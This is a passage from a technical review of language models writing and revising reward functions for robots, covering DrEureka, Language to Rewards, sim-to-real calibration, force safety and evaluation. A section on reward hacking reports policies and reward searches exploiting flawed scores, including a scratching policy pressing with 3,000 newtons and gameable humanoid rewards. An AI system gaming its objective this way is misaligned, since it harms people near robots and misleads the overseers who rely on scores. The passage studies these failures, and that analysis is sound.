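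Rewards from a language model usually fall outside both results. A revision in the style of Eureka replaces the whole reward, so there is no base reward for the theorem to apply to. The individual terms rarely have the required form either. In the hand-rotation example, the first term gives up to 1 point on every step that the object stays near its target, and nothing subtracts those points when the object leaves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) likewise treats adding a bonus and replacing the reward as separate cases. The review also warns that optimality guarantees hold only under certain conditions when a system uses stored experience, learned critics or reward normalisation.

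If a team fixed the base reward and let the language model write only the potential, the theorem would apply again. Revisions could then make learning faster or slower without changing which behaviour is best. They could still affect what the robot learns, since training often stops far short of the best policy. Wu and colleagues tried to smooth their switch at epoch 50 by using the old critic's predictions as a potential. The final score was 0.036, compared with 0.163 for an abrupt switch.

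Potential-based shaping also adds no safety that the base reward lacks. If the base reward counts scratching but not force, a policy that scratches by pressing with 3,000 newtons can still be the best one. Writing a force penalty into the potential does not fix this. For example, if the potential is minus the contact force and there is no discounting, the robot loses 3,000 points when the force rises from 0 to 3,000 newtons and regains them all when it drops back to 0. Limits on force have to go into the base reward or, better, into a separate constraint.

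### Giving a working robot a new reward

Some systems skip training after a revision altogether. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues connect GPT-4 to a planner that works out the robot's movements as it goes. Their reward is a sum of ready-made penalties:

$$r(s,a)=-\sum_i w_i\,n_i\big(e_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $e_i$ measures an error, such as the gap between the robot's height and a target height $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns the error into a penalty that is smallest when the error is zero, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight.

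A person types an instruction, such as one telling a robot dog to stand on two feet. One call to GPT-4 expands it into a description of the pose, with the torso pitched up by 90 degrees and its centre 0.7 metres off the ground. Another call turns the description into code that sets the reward's targets and weights. The planner then simulates possible movements, chooses a sequence that scores well, carries out the current step and plans again. In one simulated demonstration, a person taught the dog to moonwalk with four instructions. The robot had got the moonwalk wrong, so the last instruction explained what a moonwalk is.

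This format prevents some mistakes. Weights cannot be negative, so GPT-4 cannot turn a penalty into a reward. It also cannot write a new penalty that shrinks as the robot spins faster, as it did for the robotic hand in Eureka. It can still choose a dangerous target or leave out a term that the task needs.

The system solved about 90 per cent of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50 per cent for a method that combined ready-made skills. On a real robot arm, it picked up an apple and a puzzle cube in 7 of 10 attempts each, and opened a drawer in 8 of 10. With so few attempts, a result of 7 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 35 to 93 per cent. Yu and colleagues did not report contact forces.

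The planner sometimes found fast, acrobatic movements that the real hardware could not perform, so the researchers added a reward term to encourage steady motion. In their examples, GPT-4 writes this term as a line of code, so a later revision could remove it by leaving out that line, unless other software puts it back. Anything that keeps the robot within its physical limits should be placed where the language model cannot edit it.

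A different approach trains a policy in advance to cope with rewards that nobody has written yet. Researchers call this *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, and they call the trained system a *behaviour foundation model*. In the version that Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, the system first explores without any reward. It learns a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers $z$, and a set of features $B(s)$ that describes each state. Given a new reward, it works out a label from a sample of stored states:

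$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big]$$

The robot then follows the policy with that label, without further training. A language model could write $r$ as a program, and running that program on the stored states would produce a new behaviour almost immediately.

A safety penalty can have very little effect on that average. If dangerous contact occurs in 1 of every 10,000 stored states, a penalty of 100 points contributes only 0.01 points on average, and the features may not distinguish those states from harmless ones. Even a correctly written penalty would then have almost no effect on the robot. Before relying on such a system, a team should add and remove the penalty and check that the contact forces change.

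### The delay before a correction takes effect

A language model is far too slow to control a robot's contact with its surroundings. If the two model calls in Language to Rewards take 4 seconds together and the robot chooses an action 100 times a second, the robot takes 400 actions under the old reward before the correction arrives. A tool moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 40 centimetres in that time.

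Force builds much faster than that. If the tool keeps moving at the same speed into a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the force rises by 1 newton every millisecond. It passes 20 newtons after two control steps, so a correction such as "press more gently" would arrive several seconds too late. Only a mechanism that runs at the controller's speed, such as a force limit or a safety filter, can respond in time.

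The delay is a problem even when nothing is going wrong. The person's comment describes what the robot was doing several seconds ago, and by the time the new reward arrives, the tool may be somewhere else, perhaps already touching the patient. A planner will act on the new reward at its next step, which could make the robot move suddenly during contact. It would be safer to move the tool away from the patient, change the reward while the robot is stationary, and restart slowly.

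### Checks that immediate revision removes

An immediate revision takes away most of the evidence that a simulated training run would provide.

| Evidence about the new reward | After a simulated training run | When the robot acts on it at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program runs and returns valid numbers | Available | Available |
| Task success over many episodes | Available | Missing |
| Peak forces over many episodes | Available if the simulator records them | Missing |
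| Value of each reward term during training | Available | Missing |
| Comparison with other candidate rewards | Available | Missing unless the system pauses to simulate them |
| A person watching the behaviour | Before the robot is used | While the robot is moving |

Yu and colleagues tested their system in simulation, generating 10 rewards for each task and running each one 50 times. The results show how often the system succeeds on tasks like those, but they don't cover the specific reward that GPT-4 writes when a user later types a new instruction.

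A planner can recover some of this evidence by simulating the robot's behaviour under the new reward before the robot moves. Suppose a care home's robot ran each revision 50 times in simulation and rejected it if the force ever exceeded the limit. Even if the simulator were perfect, 50 clean runs would still be consistent with a violation in about 6 per cent of attempts. That rate is far too high for a robot that touches people every day, though the test would catch the worst revisions.

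Fixed reward terms also let a team do some of the testing in advance. The team can choose a permitted range for each weight and target, test combinations within those ranges, and have software reject any revision outside them. It cannot test every combination, because ten settings with five values each make almost 10 million. A reward program with no fixed form cannot be limited to ranges set in advance, so each revision needs its own simulated trial before it reaches the robot.

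## What the language model does not know about the physics

A simulated trial predicts a robot's behaviour only if the simulator resembles the robot and its surroundings. Engineers call the difference between the simulator and reality the *sim-to-real gap*. A person who writes a reward by hand faces this gap too, but can push the robot, listen to its motors and look up how much torque its joints can take, while a language model has only its prompt to work from.

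### What the prompt contains

In a loop like Eureka's, each piece of information leaves something important out.

| The model receives | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- |
| A description of the task | How much force, speed or tilt is acceptable, unless someone writes the numbers down |
| Names of state variables | Their typical size, and whether the real robot can measure them |
| Part of the simulator's code | The dynamics, $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which a separate physics engine computes |
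| Averages from training | Peak values, and what the robot was doing when they occurred |

The prompt also does not describe the friction of the real floor or the delay in the real motors. No one can tell the model which states the new policy will visit, because that policy does not exist until training on the new reward has finished.

### How a sensible formula becomes unsafe

Most rewards add up terms with different units, so the right weight for a term depends on how large its values get. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a hand-written reward for a four-legged robot that gives at most 0.02 points per step for matching the target forward speed. The penalty for joint acceleration is the squared acceleration times 0.000000005, so a joint accelerating at 1,000 radians per second squared incurs a penalty of 0.005 points, a quarter of the maximum speed reward. A weight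 of 0.01 looks modest in code, but it would raise the penalty for the same movement to 10,000 points, and the robot would probably learn to stand still. If the weight is far too small, the penalty has almost no effect, even though the code looks correct.

One reward function in *ECHO* (2026), a system for controlling humanoid robots, has weights ranging from 0.00000002 to 5. Nobody could guess such numbers from the names of the terms. *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model* (Zeng and Xu, 2023) reports that a language model chose relevant sensor readings and a sensible formula, but that its numbers did not suit a real robot. Zeng and Xu kept the formula and adjusted the numbers until the reward ranked the robot's simulated attempts in the same order as the language model did.

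The training feedback, like the fitness score, uses averages that hide dangerous moments. If the scratching robot presses with 3 newtons on 999 steps of an episode and 3,000 newtons on one, its average force is 6 newtons. If this happens in one episode in 100, the overall average is 3.03 newtons, which looks almost perfect. DrEureka's feedback does include a maximum for each reward term, but this is the highest average recorded during training, not the highest value in any episode.

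The total penalty for jerky movement can also rise when a robot moves more smoothly. In one DrEureka run, in which a robot learned to balance on a ball, this total grew from 72 to 808 after a revision, although the robot's commands changed about 40 per cent less per step than before. The total grew because the revision made the penalty's weight five times as large and the robot stayed on the ball almost four times as long.

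When force is not among the available variables, a language model may penalise a substitute. In DrEureka, GPT-4's rewards for walking include a smoothness term that penalises sudden changes in the robot's commands. Each command is a target angle for a joint, and a controller applies 20 newton-metres of torque for every radian between the target and the actual angle. If an obstacle stops a joint half a radian short of its target, the motor pushes against it with 10 newton-metres. The command stays steady, so the smoothness term does not penalise this torque.

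Simulators leave out some contacts. Ma and colleagues trained their robot to balance on a simulated rigid ball, then tested it on a soft, bouncy yoga ball. Short impacts can also fall between time steps. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes a robot arm whose real controller runs 1,000 times a second, while its simulator updates the physics 100 times a second. At the earlier example's rate of 1 newton per millisecond, contact force rises by 10 newtons between two simulated steps.

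Testing the formula on real recordings does not solve these problems. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested generated rewards on recordings of people steering a real robot through three tasks. The rewards ranked successful attempts above failed ones in about 96.5 per cent of comparisons. This is good evidence that the rewards can distinguish success from failure in movements that a person chose, but a policy trained on them might find movements that no person would make. The recordings also contained only motion, without contact force.

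### What happened on a real robot

DrEureka shows how much the missing information matters on hardware. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 to help train a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, to walk at 2 metres per second. They trained the policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on the real robot on a five-metre track. GPT-4 wrote the reward using Eureka's search and chose the settings for domain randomisation, which varies physical parameters such as friction across simulated episodes so that the policy tolerates differences in the real world.

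The plain Eureka prompt asked only for a forward speed of exactly 2 metres per second. DrEureka added a *safety instruction*. It explained that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso level and about 0.34 metres high, and the legs moving smoothly within their joint limits. GPT-4's final reward was

$$r = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5g}\; L\; e^{-0.1\Delta a}$$

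where $v$ is forward speed, $h$ is torso height, $g$ measures tilt, and $\Delta a$ is the change in the robot's commands since the last step. $L$ is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. Because GPT-4 multiplied the terms, a robot that runs at the right speed with its torso 20 centimetres too low earns only 37 per cent of the full reward. The reward from the plain prompt had no term for height. Neither reward measured torque or contact force.

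| Reward | Domain randomisation | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | Human-designed | 1.35 ± 0.16 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, average of 16 settings | 1.66 ± 0.25 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, best of 16 settings | 1.83 ± 0.07 |
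| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 ± 0.44 |

Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the safety instruction, because neither policy had domain randomisation. The policy trained without the instruction was faster in simulation, at 1.83 metres per second compared with 1.70, but it moved with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground. A team choosing by simulated speed would have picked this policy, which fell on its face at the starting line of the real track.

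Ma and colleagues compared one final reward from each prompt, so luck in the search could explain some of the difference. The instruction to GPT-4 also specified the robot's posture, including a height in metres. The experiment therefore supports giving the model specific physical requirements, but it doesn't show that a general request for safety would have worked.

With human-designed randomisation, GPT-4's reward and the human one produced speeds of 1.35 and 1.32, which is no real difference. Most of DrEureka's advantage over the human design therefore seems to come from the randomisation settings. GPT-4's reward did better in a separate simulation test, also with human-designed randomisation. Policies trained with it learned faster and reached a higher level, while those trained with the human reward made little progress unless the target speed increased gradually during training.

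Ma and colleagues could not tell in advance which policy would work best, so they ran the policies from all 16 settings on the robot. The top speed of 1.83 is the best of those results, picked afterwards, so the average of 1.66 is a better guide to what a team could expect from one setting.

Ma and colleagues also trained a robotic hand to turn a cube. Over 20 seconds, DrEureka's policies turned it by 4.67 radians on average, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. But the human-designed policy held the cube for the full 20 seconds in every trial, while DrEureka's dropped it after 16.3 seconds on average.

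### Measuring what a policy can tolerate

Before GPT-4 chose the randomisation settings, DrEureka measured a range for each physical parameter:

1. Train a policy on the final reward without domain randomisation.
2. Change one parameter in the simulator, leaving the others at their default values.
3. Run the policy and check whether it still succeeds.
4. Repeat with other values, and record the lowest and highest at which it succeeds.

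GPT-4 then received these ranges and chose settings within them. The table gives four examples from the walking task.

| Parameter | Values searched | Measured range | One of GPT-4's choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
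| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment without the measured ranges. In one version GPT-4 saw only the parameters' names, and in another it also saw the wide ranges of values searched. In each version, 15 of the 16 resulting policies were jerky and dangerous on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the protection that cuts power to the motors. Settings near the search limits would explain this, because a small robot can't learn to walk while its centre of mass shifts by several metres.

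The measured ranges show what one policy can tolerate in simulation, not what conditions are like in the real world. The friction test did not narrow the range. Changing one parameter at a time also misses combinations, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor. Because a revised reward trains a different policy, a team should measure the ranges again after each revision.

Despite these failures, GPT-4 seems to have known something useful about physics, because it chose well within the measured ranges. Policies trained with its choices averaged 1.66 metres per second, compared with 0.98 for random choices from the same ranges and 1.43 for the ranges at full width. A search method that learned from trials on the real robot reached 1.46. Policies trained on the full ranges also put more torque on the real robot's hips.

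GPT-4's explanations made physical sense. For example, it kept bounciness low because the task did not involve bouncing, and it used small changes in gravity to imitate gentle slopes. It could judge which properties mattered and how they might plausibly vary, but it needed measurements to get the scale right. It failed when given only the properties' names, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the human-designed settings available online.

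### Whether newer models narrow the gap

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might choose workable settings from the names alone. Recent tests have had mixed results. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models 105 mechanics problems in the MuJoCo simulator. The models had to take their own measurements, for instance by pushing an object and watching it slide to work out its friction. Numerical answers had to be within about 5 per cent of the true value.

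The models' overall accuracy ranged from 25 to 67 per cent. They did best on simple questions that needed no exact number, scoring up to 80 per cent. Most scored below 30 per cent on the hardest category of single-concept problems, which required several measurements, each depending on the last, such as tilting a slope by different amounts to find the angle at which an object starts to slide. Chan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor experimental method. The models answered too early or did not use the simulator's readings consistently, even when they understood the concepts.

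A model that revises rewards can rely on general knowledge and change a weight without checking it against the logs. *QuantiPhy* (2025) found similar behaviour in ChatGPT-5.1, the best performer in its tests of measuring motion from video. In some examples the model correctly used a given length to work out an object's speed. In others it largely ignored both the video and the length and relied on general knowledge. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate the model's reasoning, so they do not show how often each behaviour occurs.

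A model that writes reward functions also needs to recognise when it lacks the evidence to choose a number. *PhysVista* (2026) tests this directly. One question is whether the friction coefficient between a hoop and a person's clothing is below 0.3, and one of the answer options is that the evidence is insufficient. Other tests cover contact less well. *PhysicsMind* (2026), for example, tests three laws of mechanics in tabletop scenes but leaves friction and elastic collisions for future work.

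Newer models seem to make much better use of evidence from a simulator when they can run a program, see it fail and repair it. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes ASPIRE, a system that writes and repairs programs for controlling robots. On three sets of simulated tasks, repeated debugging reached success rates of 96 to 99 per cent with Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, compared with 62 per cent with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. However, ASPIRE writes control programs instead of rewards, and these figures measure task success, not force.

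Even a model that reasons better needs measurements, because it cannot work out the friction of a particular floor or the delay in a particular motor from variable names. Claude Opus 5 wrote the reward behind the 3,000-newton press in the BIRD comparison. Li and colleagues argue that because programs have become easy to write, the main difficulty is increasingly getting trustworthy evidence about what they do.

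### Supplying the missing measurements

The easiest remedy is a better training log. For every force, torque and speed that matters, the log should include the highest value in each episode, how long the value stayed above the limit, and what the robot was doing at the time. The simulator should record these values at every physics step, not just when the policy acts, which is usually less often. The language model can then detect a single violent press that would be lost in an average. The accuracy of the recorded peaks still depends on how well the simulator models contact.

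Hardware can provide the evidence that a simulator lacks. *AnyBipe* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model measurements from a second simulator and from a real two-legged robot. In each round, the model writes 16 rewards, and the three best policies move to the second simulator, where software checks for problems such as falls, excessive torque and joints beyond their limits. If a policy passes, the system runs it on the robot and recalculates the reward terms from the robot's sensor readings. The model can then compare each term's value in training with its value on the robot.

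Results from a robot called P1 show why this comparison helps. Its score for matching a target speed fell only slightly, from 0.89 in training to 0.85 on the real robot. But its penalty for failing to stand still more than doubled, from 5.35 to 11.20, and it stood still for only 5.8 of the required 30 seconds. A language model given these numbers could focus on the standing-still term, which had failed to transfer.

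In AnyBipe, Yao and colleagues generated 240 policies for each of three robots. Between 53 and 65 per cent passed the basic safety check, and only 15 to 26 per cent passed without warnings. One warning is for high contact force at the feet, but the researchers did not implement it for P1, the only robot they tested on hardware. They also did not compare the loop with and without hardware feedback, so the effect of that feedback on the final rewards is unclear. Using it carries a risk, because the robot has to perform the behaviour before anyone can measure it. A team should use it only after simulated checks, with a separate force limit in place and nobody within the robot's reach.

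*System identification* uses real measurements to correct the simulator itself. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) gives a standard form of the calculation for a legged robot:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t} \big\| f(s_t,a_t;\theta) - s_{t+1} \big\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ contains unknown parameters such as masses, friction and motor settings, and $f$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state. The calculation finds the parameters that give the simulator the best total fit to the real robot's recordings. The result depends on which sensors the robot has. If the robot records joint positions but not contact force, a simulator can fit the data well and still predict the wrong force. For example, *X2Real* (2026) adjusts only the settings of a simulated arm's controller to match recorded movements, and names force sensing as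 a promising next step.

A sum of errors can hide peaks, as an average can. *SimVLA* (2026) uses a stricter test, accepting a simulator's settings only if errors in the tool's position, its rotation and the joint angles all stay below fixed thresholds at every time step. A team with a force sensor could add a threshold for contact force.

Vision-language models can help calibrate the simulator too. In *Vid2Sid* (2026), a model compares videos of a real and a simulated robot, describes the difference (for example, that a simulated tentacle swings too fast) and suggests new parameters. *Swim2Real* (2026) applies a similar idea to a soft robotic fish and checks each suggestion against measured errors in marker positions. This check can reveal when a suggestion that sounds plausible makes the simulator less accurate.

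A calibrated simulator can become unreliable again when the reward changes. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a simulator fitted to one policy's behaviour can remain wrong in situations that the policy never reached. Recordings of a robot scratching gently contain little information about what happens when it presses hard, which a revised reward may teach it to do. The review recommends collecting data on behaviour that later policies are likely to try, and testing the simulator at speeds, loads and contact points outside the original data. For the scratching robot, a team could press the tool against an instrumented dummy arm at a range of forces and compare the readings with the simulator's predictions.

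These tests also help to separate wrong parameters from missing physics. Better data can correct a friction value, but if the simulator treats a soft ball as rigid, changing the friction will not make the ball deform. If the simulated force stays wrong whatever the parameters, the team needs a better contact model before it can trust any reward revision that depends on that force.

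## Measuring the gap between high scores and safe behaviour

Once a simulator reproduces contact forces well enough, a team can compare a policy's score with its behaviour. If a high-scoring policy behaves dangerously, the right fix depends on the cause. Adding a force penalty will not help if the reward already has one that is too small, or if the policy is exploiting an error in the simulator.

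### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising a score through behaviour that the designer did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2022. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the score that the system optimises, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the score that the designer really cares about. The two scores are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

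$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but makes things worse. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, if policies can mix actions in any proportions, two scores avoid this problem only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. A robot's reward function almost never meets that condition, so nearly every reward can be hacked in principle. In practice, the danger depends on whether training finds the harmful policy and how harmful that policy is.

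A policy can exploit its reward function. Revising the reward adds a second opportunity for exploitation, because the search over reward functions can exploit the fitness measure by keeping the reward that led to the policy's exploit.

Earlier work suggests that the problem grows with ability. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards and found that more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward while doing worse at the intended task. In 2024, Pan, Jones and colleagues reported a related effect in language models without any training. A model that repeatedly rewrote its social media posts to gain engagement also made them more toxic. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites both papers and suggests that better reward-writing methods will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless natural behaviour becomes part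 of the objective or the feedback. Its experiments did not vary the language model, so they cannot show whether stronger models widen the gap.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | What the data show | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing safety term | Force passes the limit, but no reward term responds | Score two recordings that differ only in force and see whether they earn the same |
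| Wrong weight | The penalty appears at each violation, but violent episodes still earn more | Compare the penalty with the reward gained by the violation |
| Fitness measure that a policy can game | Fitness is high, but people do not accept the behaviour as the task | Write a policy that cheats on purpose and see what it scores |
| Judge that cannot see the relevant quantity | Verdicts stay the same when the sensor readings change | Show the judge gentle and violent successes |
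| Simulator error | The score falls sharply when the simulator's settings change | Halve the time step or use a second simulator |

A wrong penalty weight is easy to miss because the penalty still looks active in the log. Suppose the scratching robot loses 5 points for a hard impact, but approaching faster lets it start scratching 20 steps sooner, at 1 point per step. The robot then gains a net 15 points from each fast approach. Doubling the penalty still leaves a gain of 10, and the robot has a reason to slow down only once the penalty exceeds 20.

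A fitness measure can fail because of an ordinary bug. Li and colleagues describe an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs, including a success check that counted a bottle knocked off a table as placed in a bin. A search that uses such a check would keep any reward that taught the robot to knock bottles over.

Simulator errors usually involve contact or unrealistic motors. For instance, if a tool sinks into a surface between two time steps, the simulator may push it back out with far too much force, and a policy can learn to use that push. Halving the time step should reduce the effect. A policy that relies on realistic physics should behave much as before, so a large change in score is a warning that the policy may be exploiting a simulator error.

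Several causes can operate together. Poor performance alone is not a behaviour discrepancy, because a robot that never reaches the patient may have a sensible reward that is too hard to learn from.

### What human raters saw

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested its benchmark scores against human judgement. Two raters, both authors of the paper, watched 257 clips of trained policies from 22 tasks and rated how fully each policy completed the task and how natural the behaviour looked. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

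The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Suite | Rank correlation | 95 per cent interval | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
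| Assistax (care tasks) | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two weakest correlations seem to have opposite explanations. On the care tasks, people's ratings were too high. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the target. On the humanoid tasks, the benchmark scores were too high, because the benchmark rewards posture and forward speed without requiring a recognisable walk or crawl. A team therefore cannot settle every disagreement by defaulting to either the human ratings or the benchmark scores.

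Of 67 humanoid policies, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. To test whether the reference reward was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards. This is good evidence that the reward can be gamed, because neither policy came from a learning algorithm that might have found an obscure trick.

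Naturalness is an imperfect measure of safety, because a strange gait may harm nobody, while an arm that looks gentle on video may press dangerously hard. The raters also agreed less about naturalness than about completion, with correlations between their ratings of 0.54 and 0.83 respectively. With only two raters, the study is better at identifying misleading scores than at establishing what most people would accept.

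The clearest physical danger came from the scratching policy, which pressed on the patient's arm with 3,000 newtons of force. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people, limits sustained contact to 150 newtons on the upper arm and 160 on the forearm, and allows twice as much for a brief impact. The policy's force was roughly ten times the limit for a brief impact. The specification was written for workplaces, and a frail patient may need a lower limit.

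The Assistax reference reward includes terms for contact force, so a missing term does not explain this result. More likely, one very bad moment barely lowers a total summed over 1,000 steps. The same policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax measure of human preferences. A team can keep a second measure like this out of the search and compare it with the fitness score afterwards.

### Why choosing the best candidate can favour force

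A search can select for dangerous behaviour even if none of the language model's rewards is designed to encourage it. If pressing harder helps the scratching robot stay on its target, the trained policies with the highest fitness will tend to press harder than average.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between fitness and peak force across candidates. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected peak force of the candidate with the highest fitness is

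$$\mathbb{E}[\text{peak force of winner}] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,m_N$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of peak force, and $m_N$ is the expected highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table assumes a mean of 20 newtons, a standard deviation of 5, a correlation of 0.5 and a safety limit of 30 newtons.

| Candidates trained | Expected peak force of the winner | Chance that the winner exceeds 30 newtons |
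| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0 | 2% |
| 8 | 23.6 | About 8% |
| 40 | 25.4 | About 15% |
| 400 | 27.4 | About 28% |

Only the number of candidates changes between the first row and the last, not how violent they are. Real searches can give worse results, because the language model revises the winning reward and may strengthen whatever made it win.

The correlation between peak force and fitness can also be zero or negative. If hard presses knock the tool off its target, choosing by fitness favours gentler policies. A team can check the relationship by plotting peak force against fitness for every candidate it trains, including those it doesn't select. It can also reject any policy that exceeds the force limit, then compare the fitness of the rest. This prevents a policy with a measured violation from being selected for its higher score, although a policy that stayed within the limit in a few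 test episodes may still exceed it in others.

### A small experiment on refinement and penalties

One student course project measured task success and roughness separately for rewards written by GPT-4o. The students trained a simulated arm to pick up and place an object, and to slide an object to a target. They compared a reward written in one attempt with one refined in the style of Eureka, then tried three changes meant to make the refined reward safer:

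- A *KL penalty* discouraged the policy from moving far from another policy that had trained on task success alone.
- An *ensemble* used the lowest score from three generated rewards at each step.
- A *physics penalty* subtracted points for large commands, sudden changes and signs of rough handling, such as high object speed.

In the table, success and violation rates are percentages. The reward–success correlation measures whether successful episodes earned more reward than failed ones.

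| Task and reward | Success | Reward–success correlation | Large-command violations | Jerk violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick and place, one attempt | 37 | 0.88 | 34.1 | 31.8 |
| Pick and place, refined | 52 | 0.96 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Pick and place, KL penalty | 93 | 0.72 | 23.3 | 57.5 |
| Pick and place, ensemble | 4 | 0.97 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Pick and place, physics penalty | 3 | 0.99 | 59.2 | 0.1 |
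| Sliding, one attempt | 14 | 0.28 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Sliding, refined | 64 | 0.87 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Sliding, KL penalty | 58 | 0.87 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| Sliding, ensemble | 52 | 0.79 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Sliding, physics penalty | 62 | 0.82 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The original sliding reward gave no bonus for finishing, so a near miss could earn almost as much as a success. Refinement corrected much of that problem and raised sliding success from 14 to 64 per cent, but jerk violations also rose, from 8.8 to 14.3 per cent. Large-command violations fell on both tasks, so the motion did not become rougher by every measure.

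The KL penalty made pick and place far more successful but also more than doubled jerk violations. Choosing a policy by success rate alone would therefore favour the one with more violations.

The physics penalty worked well for sliding, where success fell by only two points. On pick and place, it cut success to 3 per cent, and large-command violations rose to 59.2 per cent even though the penalty covered large commands. Jerk violations almost disappeared. This pattern is consistent with an arm holding a large command steady, though the students describe the motion as conservative. A penalty one-tenth as strong gave 27 per cent success on pick and place, still well below the refined reward. On sliding, the weaker penalty gave 47 per cent success, and a penalty ten times stronger than the setting in the table gave zero.

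These results are suggestive at best. The students measured the size of the robot's commands and the change from one command to the next, not force, torque or collisions. Each result uses 100 test episodes, but the students do not say how many random seeds they trained with, so a single lucky or unlucky run could explain a large difference. They also chose how strong to make the KL and physics penalties after comparing results. The project's footer is dated 2025, and the project cites a preprint from July of that year, so the students finished it in July or later.

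### Can a model judge the behaviour from video?

A search that uses only numbers can miss behaviour that would be obvious on video. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a vision-language model watches video of each policy. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, then scores the policy on each one and explains what went wrong. The system uses these explanations to revise the reward.

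In one test, researchers instructed a simulated humanoid to stand behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a goal. An early policy leaned its torso on the package instead of using its hands. The judge detected this, and the revised reward gave credit for forward movement only when both hands touched the package. Within the first two rounds, the humanoid was already completing the task every time, but its score for following the instruction was only 0.30. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68.

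Across two sets of tasks, the researchers compared the system with Eureka:

| Tasks | System | Instruction alignment | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |

On the humanoid tasks, the visual judge improved alignment, but the robot succeeded slightly less often. In a further test on two tasks, adding the visual analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so the visual analysis seems to account for most of the system's improvement in alignment.

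GPT-4.1, rather than people, assigned the alignment scores. GPT-5 wrote the rewards and judged policies during the search, so the two models may have missed the same problems. Lee and colleagues also gave the judge the value of each reward term at each step. In the package example, the judge cited a low hand-contact value as evidence, so it was not relying on the images alone. A team could also give the judge the measured force at each step.

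Judging from images alone is much less reliable. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On assembly tasks that depend on close contact, no model scored above 0.60.

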